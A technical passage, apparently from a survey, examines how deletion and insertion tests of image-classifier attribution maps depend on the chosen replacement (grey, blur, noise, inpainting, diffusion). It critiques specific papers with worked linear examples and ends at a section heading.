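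Zhang and McMillan's remedy blocks any optimisation step that would push a hidden activation further from its value on the original picture. The strictest version lowered $\rho$ to 0.360 and 0.422, with insertion scores of 0.512 and 0.590, and cut the success rate on black pictures to 0.1%. On DeiT-Small, a transformer, the black-picture test again separated the two versions, but a patch-based $\rho$ did not distinguish EQO from two established methods.

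These results are from the insertion test. EQO's deletion scores on ImageNet, 0.185 and 0.207, were the worst in the comparison, so a researcher who ran both tests would have had reason to be suspicious. No established method showed the same failure.

In principle, a map can also get a good deletion score because the grey patch itself lowers the output. Consider a toy model in which region A holds the dog and region B holds grass. The output is 6 when the dog is visible, but a unit that detects the outline of a grey patch on grass subtracts 10, with a floor of zero. That unit never fires on natural photographs. Deleting A first gives outputs of 6, 0, 0, and so does deleting B first. Both orders therefore have a deletion score of 0.25 after dividing by the starting output, and the test rates a map that marks the grass as highly as one that marks the dog. If the outline unit is held at zero,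 deleting B first gives 6, 6, 0 and a score of 0.75, while deleting A first still scores 0.25.

### Perturbing real brains

Neuroscientists face this problem with much cruder tools. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) describes the activity of a group of neurons as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. It calls the set of patterns that occur during a task the intrinsic manifold. Electrical or optical stimulation can produce a pattern on this manifold or one that never occurs naturally.

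Whether a change is on-manifold depends on which neurons the experimenter counts. Suppose the activity of neuron 1 always equals the sum of the activities of neurons 2 and 3. An experimenter sets neurons 2 and 3 to (1, 1), which occurs naturally, while neuron 1 stays at 0. The change is on-manifold for neurons 2 and 3 but off-manifold for all three together, because neuron 1 should be at 2.

Jazayeri and Afraz conclude that every perturbation of a chosen group of neurons is off-manifold at some scale, because it breaks the group's correlations with other neurons. Setting a variable from outside involves breaking such correlations. The same is true of images. If a patch of real grass is pasted over a dog's face, the patch looks natural by itself, but the image now shows a dog's body with grass where the face should be.

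They also argue that a positive result from an off-manifold perturbation is more informative than a negative one. If an unnatural perturbation controls behaviour selectively, the neurons matter, and the unnatural part of the change probably didn't. If nothing happens, the experimenter learns very little. In one study of mice, silencing the premotor cortex on one side did not affect the selectivity of the activity that prepares a movement. Silencing both sides disrupted it strongly, even after allowing for the larger volume silenced, apparently because each side could compensate for the other. Similarly, the two goldfish don't show up in an occlusion map because each can compensate for the other when it is covered.

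An occlusion test can check whether an effect is selective by comparing logits, for example by measuring whether covering the dog's face lowers the "Pomeranian" logit more than the "tennis ball" logit. If all the logits fall together, the square may be disrupting the network in general. Stimulation had a similar range of effects in rats choosing between sounds. Stimulating the auditory cortex broadly made performance worse in general, while stimulating only its connections to the striatum biased choices in the direction that the neurons' tuning predicted.

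Grant and colleagues' circuit shows why Jazayeri and Afraz trust positive results too much. The patch changed the circuit's output from class B to class A, as the experimenter intended, but in one case it did so through a unit that natural activity never uses. Jazayeri and Afraz do mention that off-manifold perturbations can engage extraneous pathways. They cite an experiment that stimulated single cone cells in the human eye, at a finer scale than natural vision, and produced colours that the participants had never seen. Those strange colours revealed the problem, but a network that chooses from a fixed list of classes can't reveal it in the same way, because its output is always a class on the list.

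### Which claims survive

Whether an off-manifold perturbation is good enough depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

| Claim | Is an off-manifold result enough? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| This square lowered the logit by 7 | Yes | Nothing |
| The output can depend on these pixels | Yes, if the output changed | Nothing, because one change is enough |
| The network ignores these pixels | No | Other replacement values, and tests with other regions covered too |
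| Two networks compute different functions | Yes, if their outputs differ on the same input | Nothing |
| The dog's face raises the logit in ordinary photographs | No | Similar drops with natural-looking replacements, and a matched control |
| The original prediction relied on certain internal features | No | A test of those features, such as $\rho$ |
| A hiring model treats men and women alike | No | A comparison of its outputs for real men and women |

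Off-manifold inputs can still support claims about the network as a function over all possible inputs, and one well-chosen example can settle such a claim. Claims about ordinary photographs need evidence that the network processes the altered image in the same way as an ordinary one, and a large drop in the output is not evidence of that.

The relevant manifold may also differ from that of the training data. Suppose a network trained only on pictures from clean lenses will be used in a car whose camera collects mud. A brown blot over part of the road is off-manifold for the training set but natural on a wet track. The blot is therefore the right perturbation for testing how the network will behave on that track, and replacing it with smooth, inpainted road would misrepresent the model.

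## Choosing a fixed replacement for the removed region

Few experiments come with a natural occluder, such as mud on a lens, so the experimenter usually has to choose what replaces the removed region. A fixed replacement follows a simple rule, such as painting the region grey or blurring it, and doesn't need a second network to generate content. Such rules take little compute and are easy to reproduce. But every rule leaves some of the region's evidence in place or adds something new, and the choice of rule can determine which attribution map scores best.

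### What each replacement removes, leaves and adds

| Replacement | Removes | Leaves | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Colour and detail, unless the region was already dark | The outline of the hole | A dark shape with sharp edges |
| Dataset's mean colour | Colour and detail, unless the region was already close to that grey | The outline of the hole | A flat grey shape with sharp edges |
| Blur | Fine detail | Overall colours and coarse shapes | An out-of-focus patch |
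| Random noise | Colour and detail | The outline of the hole | Speckle |
| The region's own pixels, shuffled | Their arrangement | Their exact colours | Speckle |
| Average colour of the region or its surroundings | Detail | The general colour | A flat patch, often with fainter edges |

Replacing an image with black or with the mean colour can lower the predicted class's logit by almost the same amount, yet the two references can give very different attributions to individual pixels. *MambaLIFT* (2026), which introduces an attribution method for the VMamba family of image classifiers, compared the two colours on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Replacing the whole image with the mean colour lowered the logit by 8.94 on average, and replacing it with black lowered it by 8.93. When the method used each colour as its reference image, the resulting maps had a rank correlation of only 0.11.

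In the same comparison, blurring left some evidence behind, and narrower blurs left more. Blurring the whole picture with a standard deviation of 5 pixels lowered the logit by 5.28, about three-fifths of the drop for the mean colour. A 10-pixel blur lowered it by 7.76 and a 20-pixel blur by 8.53.

Black can also count as evidence for a class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, studied a network that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumour". After they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the network switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. They measure this effect, called missingness bias, by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after masking:

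$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Here $p_c$ is the share of intact pictures that the network assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share after random masking. If "healthy" rises from 50% to 90% of the predictions, the bias is 0.37. Part of this rise may be legitimate, since random masks sometimes cover the tumour. Sridhar and colleagues found that the skew persisted when they avoided masking the central patches, which are most likely to contain the tumour, so lost evidence is unlikely to explain all of the skew. The measure also does not detect errors that cancel out, so the bias is zero if masking turns as many "healthy" scans into "tumour" as the reverse. Masking with the mean colour instead of black helped only inconsistently.

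The effect of a plain patch depends on the network's training too. In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) covered random parts of photographs with the mean colour and tested two versions of ResNet50 on them. The standard version quickly lost confidence in the original class. The other, trained with many random alterations of the pictures, still confidently predicted the right class when much of the picture was covered. Blücher and colleagues infer that it had learned to ignore plain patches. An experimenter couldn't have predicted this difference from the masked pictures, which were the same for both networks.

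A flat colour also shows where pixels were removed. If those pixels follow the outline of a dog, the picture still contains a dog-shaped silhouette. Blücher and colleagues found that plain replacements preserved more of the original prediction when the removed pieces followed the outlines of objects than when they were squares. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a separate test, ROAD, because ROAD's developers designed it to reduce this leakage of shape information.

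Removing scattered pixels causes a different problem. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) compared removal guided by attribution maps with random removal and concluded that the output falls both because the pixels' information is lost and because isolated pixels are left behind. The second effect favours speckled maps. Filling the holes from their surroundings doesn't guarantee a fair test either. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) used simple inpainting to avoid visual artefacts, yet removal guided by one gradient-based map lowered the output fastest at first and then had little further effect. The review linked this to adversarial examples, in which small changes fool a network.

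Vision transformers can avoid the need for a replacement because they process an image as a set of patches and can run with some left out. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows several masked photographs that ResNet-50 assigned to plausible but wrong classes, while transformers that dropped the masked patches classified them correctly. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often dropping patches works. Built-in support for missing inputs doesn't always help. Sridhar and colleagues found that XGBoost, a tree-based model that accepts missing values directly, could become more biased when they used that feature.

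### Why the best order depends on the replacement

A linear model shows that the replacement would matter even if no network ever reacted to a strange edge. Let

$$f(x)=b+\sum_{i=1}^{d}w_i x_i$$

and replace the value $x_i$ with $r_i$. All the other terms stay the same, so the output falls by

$$\delta_i=w_i(x_i-r_i)$$

A deletion test that removes the regions in the order $u_1,\dots,u_d$, one per step, then has the area

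$$A=f(x)-\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left(d-k+\tfrac12\right)\delta_{u_k}$$

The factor in brackets shrinks from $d-\tfrac12$ at the first step to $\tfrac12$ at the last, because an early drop lowers more of the curve. Removing the regions in descending order of $w_i(x_i-r_i)$ therefore gives the smallest area. Changing $r$ can change that order even when the model and the picture stay the same.

The four-region example had values (4, 1, 3, 2) and weights (2, 5, 1, 0). With zeros as the replacement, the drops are 8, 5, 3 and 0. If every replacement is 1 instead, the drops are 6, 0, 2 and 0. Map P removes the regions in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and map Q in the order 1, 3, 2, 4.

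| Replacement | Map | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | P | 16, 8, 3, 0, 0 | 0.297 | 0.703 |
| 0 | Q | 16, 8, 5, 0, 0 | 0.328 | 0.672 |
| 1 | P | 16, 10, 10, 8, 8 | 0.625 | 0.875 |
| 1 | Q | 16, 10, 8, 8, 8 | 0.594 | 0.906 |

P scores better on both tests when the replacement value is 0, and Q scores better on both when it is 1. The result changes because region 2, which has the largest weight, already has the value 1, so replacing it with 1 does nothing. The same thing happens in a photograph when a grey square covers a grey road. Both rankings are valid, because region 2 adds 5 to the output compared with a value of 0 and nothing compared with a value of 1.

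Raw scores also can't be compared across replacements. P's deletion score rises from 0.297 to 0.625, but the average for a random order rises as well, from 0.5 to 0.75, because the fully replaced input now gives 8 instead of 0.

The formula for $\delta_i$ also shows what other replacements measure. Under blur, $r_i$ is a weighted average of the surrounding pixels, so the drop depends only on how much a pixel differs from its neighbours. Blurring the middle of a cab's plain yellow door changes nothing, even if yellow is the main evidence for "cab". Under a random replacement, the average drop depends only on the average of $r_i$. Zero-mean noise therefore has the same average effect as zeros, and shuffling a region's pixels has the same average effect as filling the region with its mean colour. Real networks can also respond to the speckle, an effect that a linear model can't represent.

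### A reversed sign in the proof about noise

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2024) uses linear models to show that the choice of replacement can favour particular attribution methods. It proves that when removed regions are set to zero, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all give the best deletion order for these models. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two images. With zero as the reference, all four methods rank the regions of a linear model by $w_i x_i$, which is how much the model's output drops when region $i$ is set to zero. The printed proof counts the steps in the wrong order, but its conclusion is correct.

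In their second proposition, they add uniform noise between 0 and 1 to the existing value. They conclude that the best order starts with the largest weight, which would make Saliency and SmoothGrad the best methods. Saliency returns the weights in a linear model, and SmoothGrad averages Saliency over noisy copies of the picture. But the noise in the proposition has a mean of one half, so adding it to region $i$ raises the output by $w_i/2$ on average. Adding noise to the region with the smallest weight first therefore gives the lowest deletion area, and their order gives the highest.

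In the four-region model, starting with the largest weight gives average outputs of 16, 18.5, 19.5, 20 and 20, with an area of 1.188 after dividing by 16. Starting with the smallest gives 16, 16, 16.5, 17.5 and 20, with an area of 1.063. Saliency would therefore come last. The broader point still holds after the correction, because the best order depends on $w$ alone under added noise but on $w_i x_i$ under zeros.

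The experiments also use a different operation from the one in the proposition, because they overwrite the pixels with noise. In a linear model, this has the same average effect as setting the pixels to 0.5, so the best deletion order ranks them by $w_i(x_i-0.5)$ and again depends on the image.

### Eleven replacements on the same maps

Picard and colleagues then tested whether the choice matters for real networks. They generated about 14,000 attribution maps for a ResNet50 on ImageNet validation pictures, using more than a dozen methods with the default settings of Xplique. They scored the maps by the logit under eleven replacements:

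- five plain colours, namely zero, a random colour, the dataset's mean, the dataset's median and the mean of the picture itself;
- two kinds of noise, uniform and normal;
- two kinds of shuffling, across the whole picture or within a small area;
- two kinds of scrambling based on the Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. One scrambles the strengths of the waves and the other their positions.

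The deletion rankings changed so much between replacements that Picard and colleagues consider the test unreliable for comparing methods. Someone promoting a new method could pick a replacement that favours it. Insertion rankings were much steadier on this network. On a vision transformer, with 6,000 maps and nine replacements, deletion rankings were just as unstable, and insertion rankings also became slightly unstable.

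They don't take insertion's steadiness as evidence that it is the better test. For each step, they measured the distance between the altered picture's activations and those of the nearest natural example. They reported that 80% of insertion's area under the curve comes from out-of-distribution pictures, while most of deletion's comes from pictures close to natural ones. They suggest that the map that brings the picture close to natural ones in the fewest steps scores best on insertion, and that the same maps do this well whatever the starting canvas.

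Part of the 80% result follows from the shapes of the curves. A good deletion curve falls quickly, so most of its area lies over the first few steps, when the picture is nearly intact. An insertion curve starts at the fully replaced picture and stays high after it has risen, so its area is spread over most of the run. If Picard and colleagues added up the area from the start until it reached 80%, as their description suggests, they had to include the least natural steps of insertion, whereas counting back from the end would have included the most natural ones. The share of the area is also a poor measure of which steps decide the ranking, because two maps' scores differ only where their curves separate. If the insertion curves separate mostly in the early steps, though, the objection to insertion stands.

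The eleven replacements don't include blur, although insertion usually starts from a blurred image. The results show that insertion can be steady across many replacements, but they don't directly test the blurred version that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced.

### Removing information without making the picture strange

Picard and colleagues want a replacement to remove the region's information while keeping the picture within the network's normal range. They measure removal by how far the logits fall as the replacement covers more of the picture, and departure from the normal range by the distance from the resulting activations to the nearest natural ones. None of the existing replacements did well on both measures. Those that lowered the logits most also moved the activations furthest from natural ones.

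Falling logits are weak evidence of removal, because a replacement can lower all of them equally without changing any probability. A more direct check is to give the network pictures made entirely of one replacement. A picture with no evidence should lead to roughly equal logits for every class, but in one such test, a ResNet50 confidently predicted a class for most of the replacements. A deletion run that uses one of those replacements ends with a picture containing evidence for a class that was never in the photograph.

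To improve the trade-off, Picard and colleagues build a replacement picture for each network. They fix the strengths $r$ of the picture's waves at the average for the dataset and adjust only the positions $\varphi$, until the activations in the penultimate layer are as close to zero as possible:

$$\varphi^*=\arg\min_{\varphi}\left\lVert f_\ell\!\left(\mathcal F^{-1}(re^{i\varphi})\right)\right\rVert^2$$

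Here $f_\ell$ is the network up to its penultimate layer and $\mathcal F^{-1}$ is the inverse Fourier transform, which converts the waves back into an image. If the activations reach zero, the last layer outputs only its bias terms. The deletion test then replaces each removed pixel with the corresponding pixel of this image. The images looked very different for different networks, which supports the view that no single image is empty for all of them. In the tests, this replacement removed more information than existing ones for a given amount of strangeness.

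Deletion inserts the replacement picture piece by piece, and a piece may not be neutral even if the whole picture produces zero activations. In the four-region model, the output is 0 when every region is 0, but also when the replacement is (5, −2, 0, 0), because the first two terms are 10 and −10. With that replacement the drops are −2, 15, 3 and 0, so replacing region 1 raises the output and the best order now starts with region 2. A 224-by-224 colour picture has 150,528 pixel values, while the penultimate layer of ResNet50 has only 2,048 activations, so many different pictures could produce zero activations and still lead to different rankings of the regions.

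The evidence for the method is also partly circular, because Picard and colleagues make the image by lowering the activations and then score it with a similar measure. They note that the search may stop at an imperfect solution. Different networks get different replacements, which makes their scores hard to compare. A better trade-off would not by itself show that the resulting ranking of maps is correct.

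Picard and colleagues argue that the replacement should not depend on the image, because a generative model may restore the evidence that the test is meant to remove. Blücher and colleagues instead favour generated content when there is enough compute.

### The dispute over Symmetric Relevance Gain

Blücher and colleagues tried to make the ranking of attribution methods less sensitive to the replacement by changing the score. They combined five replacements, four region sizes and two versions of ResNet50 into 40 versions of the test. The replacements were the mean colour, content from random training pictures, a colour sampled from the picture, simple inpainting and a generative model. They used each version to rank six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet pictures. Across the 40 versions, removing the most relevant regions first gave 17 different rankings, and removing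 the least relevant first gave 23.

Removing the most relevant regions first and removing the least relevant first tend to be informative under opposite conditions. If random removal lowers the output quickly, a good map can't lower it much faster, but it can keep the output high for longer by removing the least relevant regions first. If random removal lowers the output slowly, removing the most relevant regions first is more informative. Symmetric Relevance Gain (SRG) therefore subtracts the area under the most-relevant-first curve from the area under the least-relevant-first curve, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* does. When both tests use the same fixed replacement, SRG equals the insertion score minus the deletion score, and a random order scores about zero whatever the replacement.

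SRG reduced the number of different rankings to 7, and these differed in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. For LRP, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer, the variance across the 40 versions was 0.0110 with the most-relevant-first score and 0.0005 with SRG.

Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 10 replacements and 12 attribution methods and found SRG as unstable as the separate scores. They suggest that Blücher and colleagues did not include replacements that remove a lot of information.

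Counting different rankings doesn't show which set of replacements gives more stable scores, because twelve methods can be ordered in about 479 million ways and seven entries in only 5,040. The comparison of twelve methods is therefore likely to produce more rankings even if the scores are equally stable. A fairer comparison would run both sets of replacements on the same methods and report how strongly the rankings correlate.

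The linear example shows that SRG can't solve the problem in general. P scores 0.406 and Q scores 0.344 with zeros, but P scores 0.25 and Q scores 0.313 with ones, so the winner changes as it did for deletion and insertion. SRG can subtract the effect of a replacement that lowers the output too quickly or too slowly for every removal order, but it can't correct for one that changes the relative importance of the regions. Some models also can't reach the theoretical maximum of 1 that Blücher and colleagues give for SRG. For example, every map scores zero on an additive model with four equally important regions.

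The two groups also disagree about what makes a replacement good. Blücher and colleagues treat a replacement as more reliable if the network keeps predicting the original class as random regions are replaced. To Picard and colleagues, an output that stays high can mean that the replacement failed to remove the evidence. Both readings can be right. The ResNet50 that ignores plain patches keeps its prediction because the rest of the picture is enough, but a very weak blur would also get a high reliability score because it hides almost nothing.

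The results in *MambaLIFT* suggest that SRG may preserve large gaps between methods but not small ones when the replacement changes, which would make it look less stable in studies that compare many similar methods. The evaluation used the same difference between the two areas on 1,000 new photographs and two networks. With the mean colour, MambaLIFT beat MambaLRP, an adaptation of LRP, by 4.16 to 3.88 logit units on the smaller network and 3.81 to 3.72 on the larger. With a 10-pixel blur, it did not meet the criteria for a clear win on either network, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference on the larger one ran from −0.03 to 0.09. Its lead over Integrated Gradients was much larger, staying above 0.9 with both replacements on both networks.

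Some studies have nonetheless used SRG with only one replacement. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality More Than the Choice of Perturbation-based XAI Method for Image Explanations* (2024) ranked methods on three networks using only the mean colour of each picture. The larger differences it found between methods may well remain with other replacements, but we can't tell which ones would without testing them.

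### When the map and the test share a replacement

Blücher and colleagues also measured how much a method gains by using the same replacement as the test, as RISE does. They computed Shapley values for 25 regions per picture. For three of four test replacements, Shapley values computed with the same replacement had the best SRG, and for the fourth they were only 0.0015 below the best. When the test used simple inpainting, Shapley values that also used it scored 0.47, and the worst of those computed with a different replacement scored 0.40. LRP scored 0.35, so sharing the replacement explained only part of the lead over LRP.

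Gradient-based methods are less predictable. In a linear model, Integrated Gradients gives the best possible order if its reference picture matches the test's replacement. But on the smaller network in *MambaLIFT*, in a test that replaced regions with the mean colour, Integrated Gradients scored only 0.42 with the mean colour as its reference and 2.54 with random noise. The linear result therefore suggests a possible bias, which still has to be measured on the network being tested.

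### A procedure for several replacements

*From Flexibility to Manipulation* shows that seemingly innocent changes to the settings of an evaluation can greatly alter its outcome, and proposes ranking methods across many settings. For a deletion test, a researcher can apply that advice as follows:

1. Choose several replacements before looking at any scores, and make them differ in kind. The dataset's mean colour, a strong blur, noise and shuffled pixels would be a reasonable set. Record the exact values and whether the code applies them before or after preprocessing.
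2. Give the network the fully replaced picture for each one. A plain colour needs only one run, but blur and shuffling need a run for every test picture. Record the top class, its probability and the output for the class under study.
3. If the class under study still has a high output, the replacement has left evidence behind or added its own. If another class gets a high probability, treat the results with caution, because the replacement may be adding evidence for a rival. A neutral result doesn't prove that small pieces of the replacement are neutral.
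4. Run deletion and insertion with the same replacement, and include random orders as a reference.
5. Report every score separately, with the difference between maps on the same pictures and an interval for that difference.
6. Call one map better without qualification only if it wins under all the replacements that passed the checks. Otherwise, name the replacement in the claim.

Averaging over all the replacements makes it harder to pick a favourable one, but it can hide a ranking that reverses from one replacement to another. In the four-region model, P and Q have exactly the same average deletion score of 0.461 over zeros and ones, although P is better with zeros and Q with ones.

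## Replacing the region with generated or optimised content

A fixed rule fills the removed region with the same grey whatever surrounds it. A generative model uses the rest of the image to fill the region with something that could plausibly have been there. This avoids flat patches and, if the generative model is good, visible borders, so a fall in the tested model's output is less likely to be caused by the replacement itself. But the generated content may include the evidence that the experimenter wanted to remove.

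### Filling the gap from its surroundings

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, treated the missing region $R$ as unknown and averaged the classifier's output over plausible completions of the picture:

$$P(c\mid x_{\setminus R})=\mathbb{E}_{x_R\sim p(x_R\mid x_{\setminus R})}\big[P(c\mid x_{\setminus R},x_R)\big]$$

Here $c$ is the class and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the visible part of the picture. This is a conditional average over completions generated by an inpainting network. The attribution method FIDO searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the class score high when the inpainting network fills in the rest.

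They also ran an early deletion test with generated replacements. On 1,533 ImageNet images, they replaced pixels with inpainted ones in the order each map ranked them, and counted how many replacements it took to lower the class score by a given share. FIDO maps made with the same inpainting network needed the fewest, and Chang and colleagues acknowledged that these maps might be better adapted to the test. Maps made with two other fills based on the surrounding pixels also beat those made with a mean colour, blur or noise. Sharing a network with the test therefore can't explain the whole advantage over those simpler fills, although all three better fills use the surrounding pixels, as the test's fill does.

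*Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) adds an inpainting network to three attribution methods, including LIME and the sliding patch. In one example, the classifier recognised a freight car with probability 0.832. Covering part of the car with a grey square lowered the probability to 0.391. Greying out pieces of the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still there. Filling the same masks with inpainted content caused smaller drops.

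They also cut the birds out of 1,000 photographs and filled the holes in four ways. Another ImageNet classifier still named the right bird in 26.4% of the pictures with blur, 13.3% with grey, 8.9% with inpainting and 4.4% with noise. Agarwal and Nguyen concluded that inpainting removes the evidence better than blur or grey does. But noise lowered accuracy the most and looked far less natural, so low accuracy alone can't show that a removal was clean. The 8.9% with inpainting is also well above the 0.1% expected from guessing, perhaps because the surroundings suggest a particular bird or because the inpainting restored part of one.

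The inpainting network painted over the bird convincingly when given the background, but when given only the bird, it scattered feathers and beaks across the background. A test that removes the least relevant regions first is therefore harder for the generator to fill in realistically, because it ends with little more than the object. Chang and colleagues still had a reason to prefer searching for regions to keep. In a search for regions to delete, an optimiser can lower one class's score by raising any of the other 999, and their maps had more artefacts in that search.

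### What the region adds beyond its surroundings

With an ideal generator, the average drop in output is

$$f(x)-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{\setminus R},x'_R)\mid x_{\setminus R}\big]$$

where $x'_R$ is generated content. This measures what the region adds beyond what its surroundings predict. In the photograph of sheep that made a network detect a cow, the surroundings of the black sheep are white sheep. A generator would probably paint another white sheep, and if the "cow" score then fell, the test would have identified the right region. Replacing one of a Pomeranian's ears gives a less useful result. The generator paints a similar ear and the logit hardly moves, but it would be wrong to conclude that the network ignores ears.

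Picard and colleagues give the main counterexample to generated replacements. A network labels a photograph "husky" because of the snow in the background. A faithful map ranks the snow first, so the deletion test removes the snow first. The generator then fills the gap with snow again, so deleting the true cause doesn't change the output. A map that wrongly ranks the dog first scores no worse, because the generator replaces the dog with more snow. If the network outputs 1 whenever it detects snow, the output stays at 1 for most of the run under both maps, and both get almost the worst possible deletion score. Using grey as the replacement would distinguish the two maps, provided the network treats grey as neutral, because covering the snow would take the output to 0 and covering the dog would leave it at 1.

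This supports Picard and colleagues' preference for image-independent replacements if the question is whether the network relies on snow, which is what people who read attribution maps nearly always want to know. The generated replacement correctly shows only that one patch of snow adds nothing that the rest of the picture doesn't already imply.

In their second example, two maps select very different pixels, one set random-looking and the other structured, yet a diffusion model reconstructed almost the same picture from both masks. The two maps would get similar deletion scores because the generator can fill the gaps. Speckled maps are especially prone to this problem, because the pixels next to each small gap nearly determine what belongs in it.

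Estimating the average drop also takes more than one fill. Suppose 70% of the plausible fills leave the output at 1 and the other 30% reduce it to 0. The average drop is 0.3, but a test with a single fill gives a drop of either 0 or 1. Ten fills give a standard error of about 0.14, and a hundred give about 0.05.

### Diffusion with a push away from the class

In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to stop the generator from restoring the evidence. Their test, FUD, uses a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures. By removing a little noise at a time, the model turns random static into a natural-looking image.

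1. Keep the pixels that the attribution map ranks highest, and replace the rest with random noise.
2. Move the noisy part a small step towards natural pictures.
3. Overwrite the kept pixels with their original values, so that only the gap changes.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. For the last 5% of the steps, also push the picture away from the class under study.
5. Run the tested network on the finished picture and record its confidence.
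6. Repeat the whole procedure with different shares of the pixels kept.

A good map keeps the confidence high as less of the picture remains, so a higher score is better. With the push switched on, one step of the derivation is

$$x^{t-1}=x^t+c\big[\nabla_{x^t}\log P(x^t)-\nabla_{x^t}\log P(y\mid x^t)\big]+\sqrt{2c}\,\epsilon$$

where $t$ counts the steps remaining, $c$ is the step size and $\epsilon$ is fresh noise. The first gradient, called the score, points towards more natural pictures, and the diffusion model estimates it. The second points towards pictures that a classifier assigns to class $y$, and the minus sign reverses it. Zhu and colleagues leave the push out at first because a classifier's gradient means little on a picture that is mostly noise. Their printed algorithm has the switch the wrong way round and would apply the push during the early steps instead of the late ones.

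The derivation also has a gap. Zhu and colleagues justify the second term with a hypothetical probability whose gradient is opposite to that of $P(y\mid x)$, a condition that $1-P(y\mid x)$ satisfies. But the term in the update corresponds to weighting each possible fill by $1/P(y\mid x)$. If two equally natural fills leave the class probability at 0.5 and 0.01, weighting by $1-P$ makes the second about twice as likely as the first, while weighting by $1/P$ makes it fifty times as likely. The rule therefore favours content that counts against the class, rather than only avoiding new evidence for it.

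### How natural the pictures are, and how the rankings moved

Zhu and colleagues compared FUD with existing tests on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, using eleven attribution methods and two networks. They first checked whether a standard detector could distinguish the altered pictures from natural ones. They measured how often it rated a random altered picture as stranger than a random natural one, where 0.5 is chance level. On ResNet-50, the score was 0.897 for ordinary insertion and deletion and 0.686 for FUD; on a vision transformer, the scores were 0.878 and 0.645. FUD's pictures are harder to detect but still detectable, and on ResNet-50 the simple interpolation in ROAD came close to FUD, at 0.712.

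This detector computes its score from a classifier's logits and rates a picture as more natural when the logits are high. Deleting real evidence can lower the logits and make the picture rate as less natural, and restoring the evidence reverses this. A generator that put the whole dog back would therefore do very well on this detector's score.

The image-quality results have the same problem, because they measure how close the altered picture is to the original. FUD's average peak signal-to-noise ratio was 25.2 decibels, against 10.5 for insertion and deletion, which corresponds to a typical pixel error of roughly 5% of the full range against 30%. Its structural similarity, which is 1 for identical pictures, was 0.75 against 0.27. This closeness may mean that the generator restored what the test was supposed to remove, though Zhu and colleagues present it as a strength. With half the pixels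 masked according to Integrated Gradients, the similarity to the original was still 0.948, so little had been removed.

FUD ranked the attribution methods very differently from the usual tests. These are six of the eleven:

| Method | Rank by FUD | Rank by insertion | Rank by deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| AGI | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Plain gradient | 5 | 10 | 6 |
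| LA | 9 | 2 | 3 |
| ISA | 10 | 1 | 10 |

BIG and AGI are relatives of Integrated Gradients that use adversarial examples. FUD resembles insertion more than deletion, since a map scores well on both FUD and insertion if it keeps the output high with few original pixels. Yet the rank correlation between FUD and insertion across all eleven methods is −0.02. LA and ISA are earlier methods by some of the same researchers, so the new ranking doesn't favour their own work. The methods in fifth to ninth place differ by only 0.014, though, and their order could easily change on other images.

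FUD's ranking is different, but not necessarily better. Zhu and colleagues argue that it is better mainly because the network's confidence falls more steadily under FUD. They measured steadiness with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if every removal lowers the confidence. For Integrated Gradients on ResNet-50, $\tau$ rose from 0.22 to 0.69. But Integrated Gradients has the second-best ordinary deletion score, 0.053, so its deletion curve is close to zero for most of the run, and $\tau$ gives tiny fluctuations there as much weight as large ones. Also, if a model has redundant evidence, as the goldfish detector does, its confidence shouldn't fall steadily.

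Integrated Gradients may also rank high because its maps are speckled and leave small gaps that are easy to fill. A random order would leave similar gaps, so running one through FUD would show how much of the score comes from the generator, but the eleven methods don't include one.

### Does the classifier's gradient bias the test?

Pushing the generated content away from the class requires a classifier, and Zhu and colleagues describe two. Their derivation uses the network under test, but their experimental set-up steers the diffusion model with a separate pretrained classifier. Whether FUD can handle the husky example depends on which classifier is used.

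A separate classifier that recognises huskies by their faces would steer the image away from dog faces but not away from snow, so the tested network would still receive snow and the counterexample would still hold. The tested network's own gradient does steer the image away from snow, but it is applied only in the last 5% of the steps, when the diffusion model has removed most of the noise and settled the layout. It can then alter the fine detail of the snow but is unlikely to turn it into grass. Adversarial attacks also lower a network's output through small changes to fine detail.

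Using the tested network also ties the replacement to the quantity being measured, because the procedure adjusts the missing pixels to lower an output and then measures how far that output fell. If a map leaves the most sensitive pixels among the missing ones, the adjustment can lower the output further and the map scores worse. This should favour maps that keep the sensitive pixels, as many gradient-based maps do. The ranking only partly fits this expectation, because another gradient-based method, FIG, came last.

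One of Zhu and colleagues' own checks suggests that much of FUD's response to missing pixels may come from the push of the classifier's gradient. They measured, step by step, how well the classifier's confidence reflected the share of pixels kept. The measure stayed flat while the diffusion model ran alone and rose sharply once the gradient was added. Running the test three times, with no push, with the tested network's gradient and with another network's, would show whether the ranking of maps depends on the push.

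FUD is also slow. With 100 sampling steps, it took about 4 seconds per picture on a modern graphics processor, whereas setting pixels to zero takes almost no time.

### Adversarial changes as the replacement

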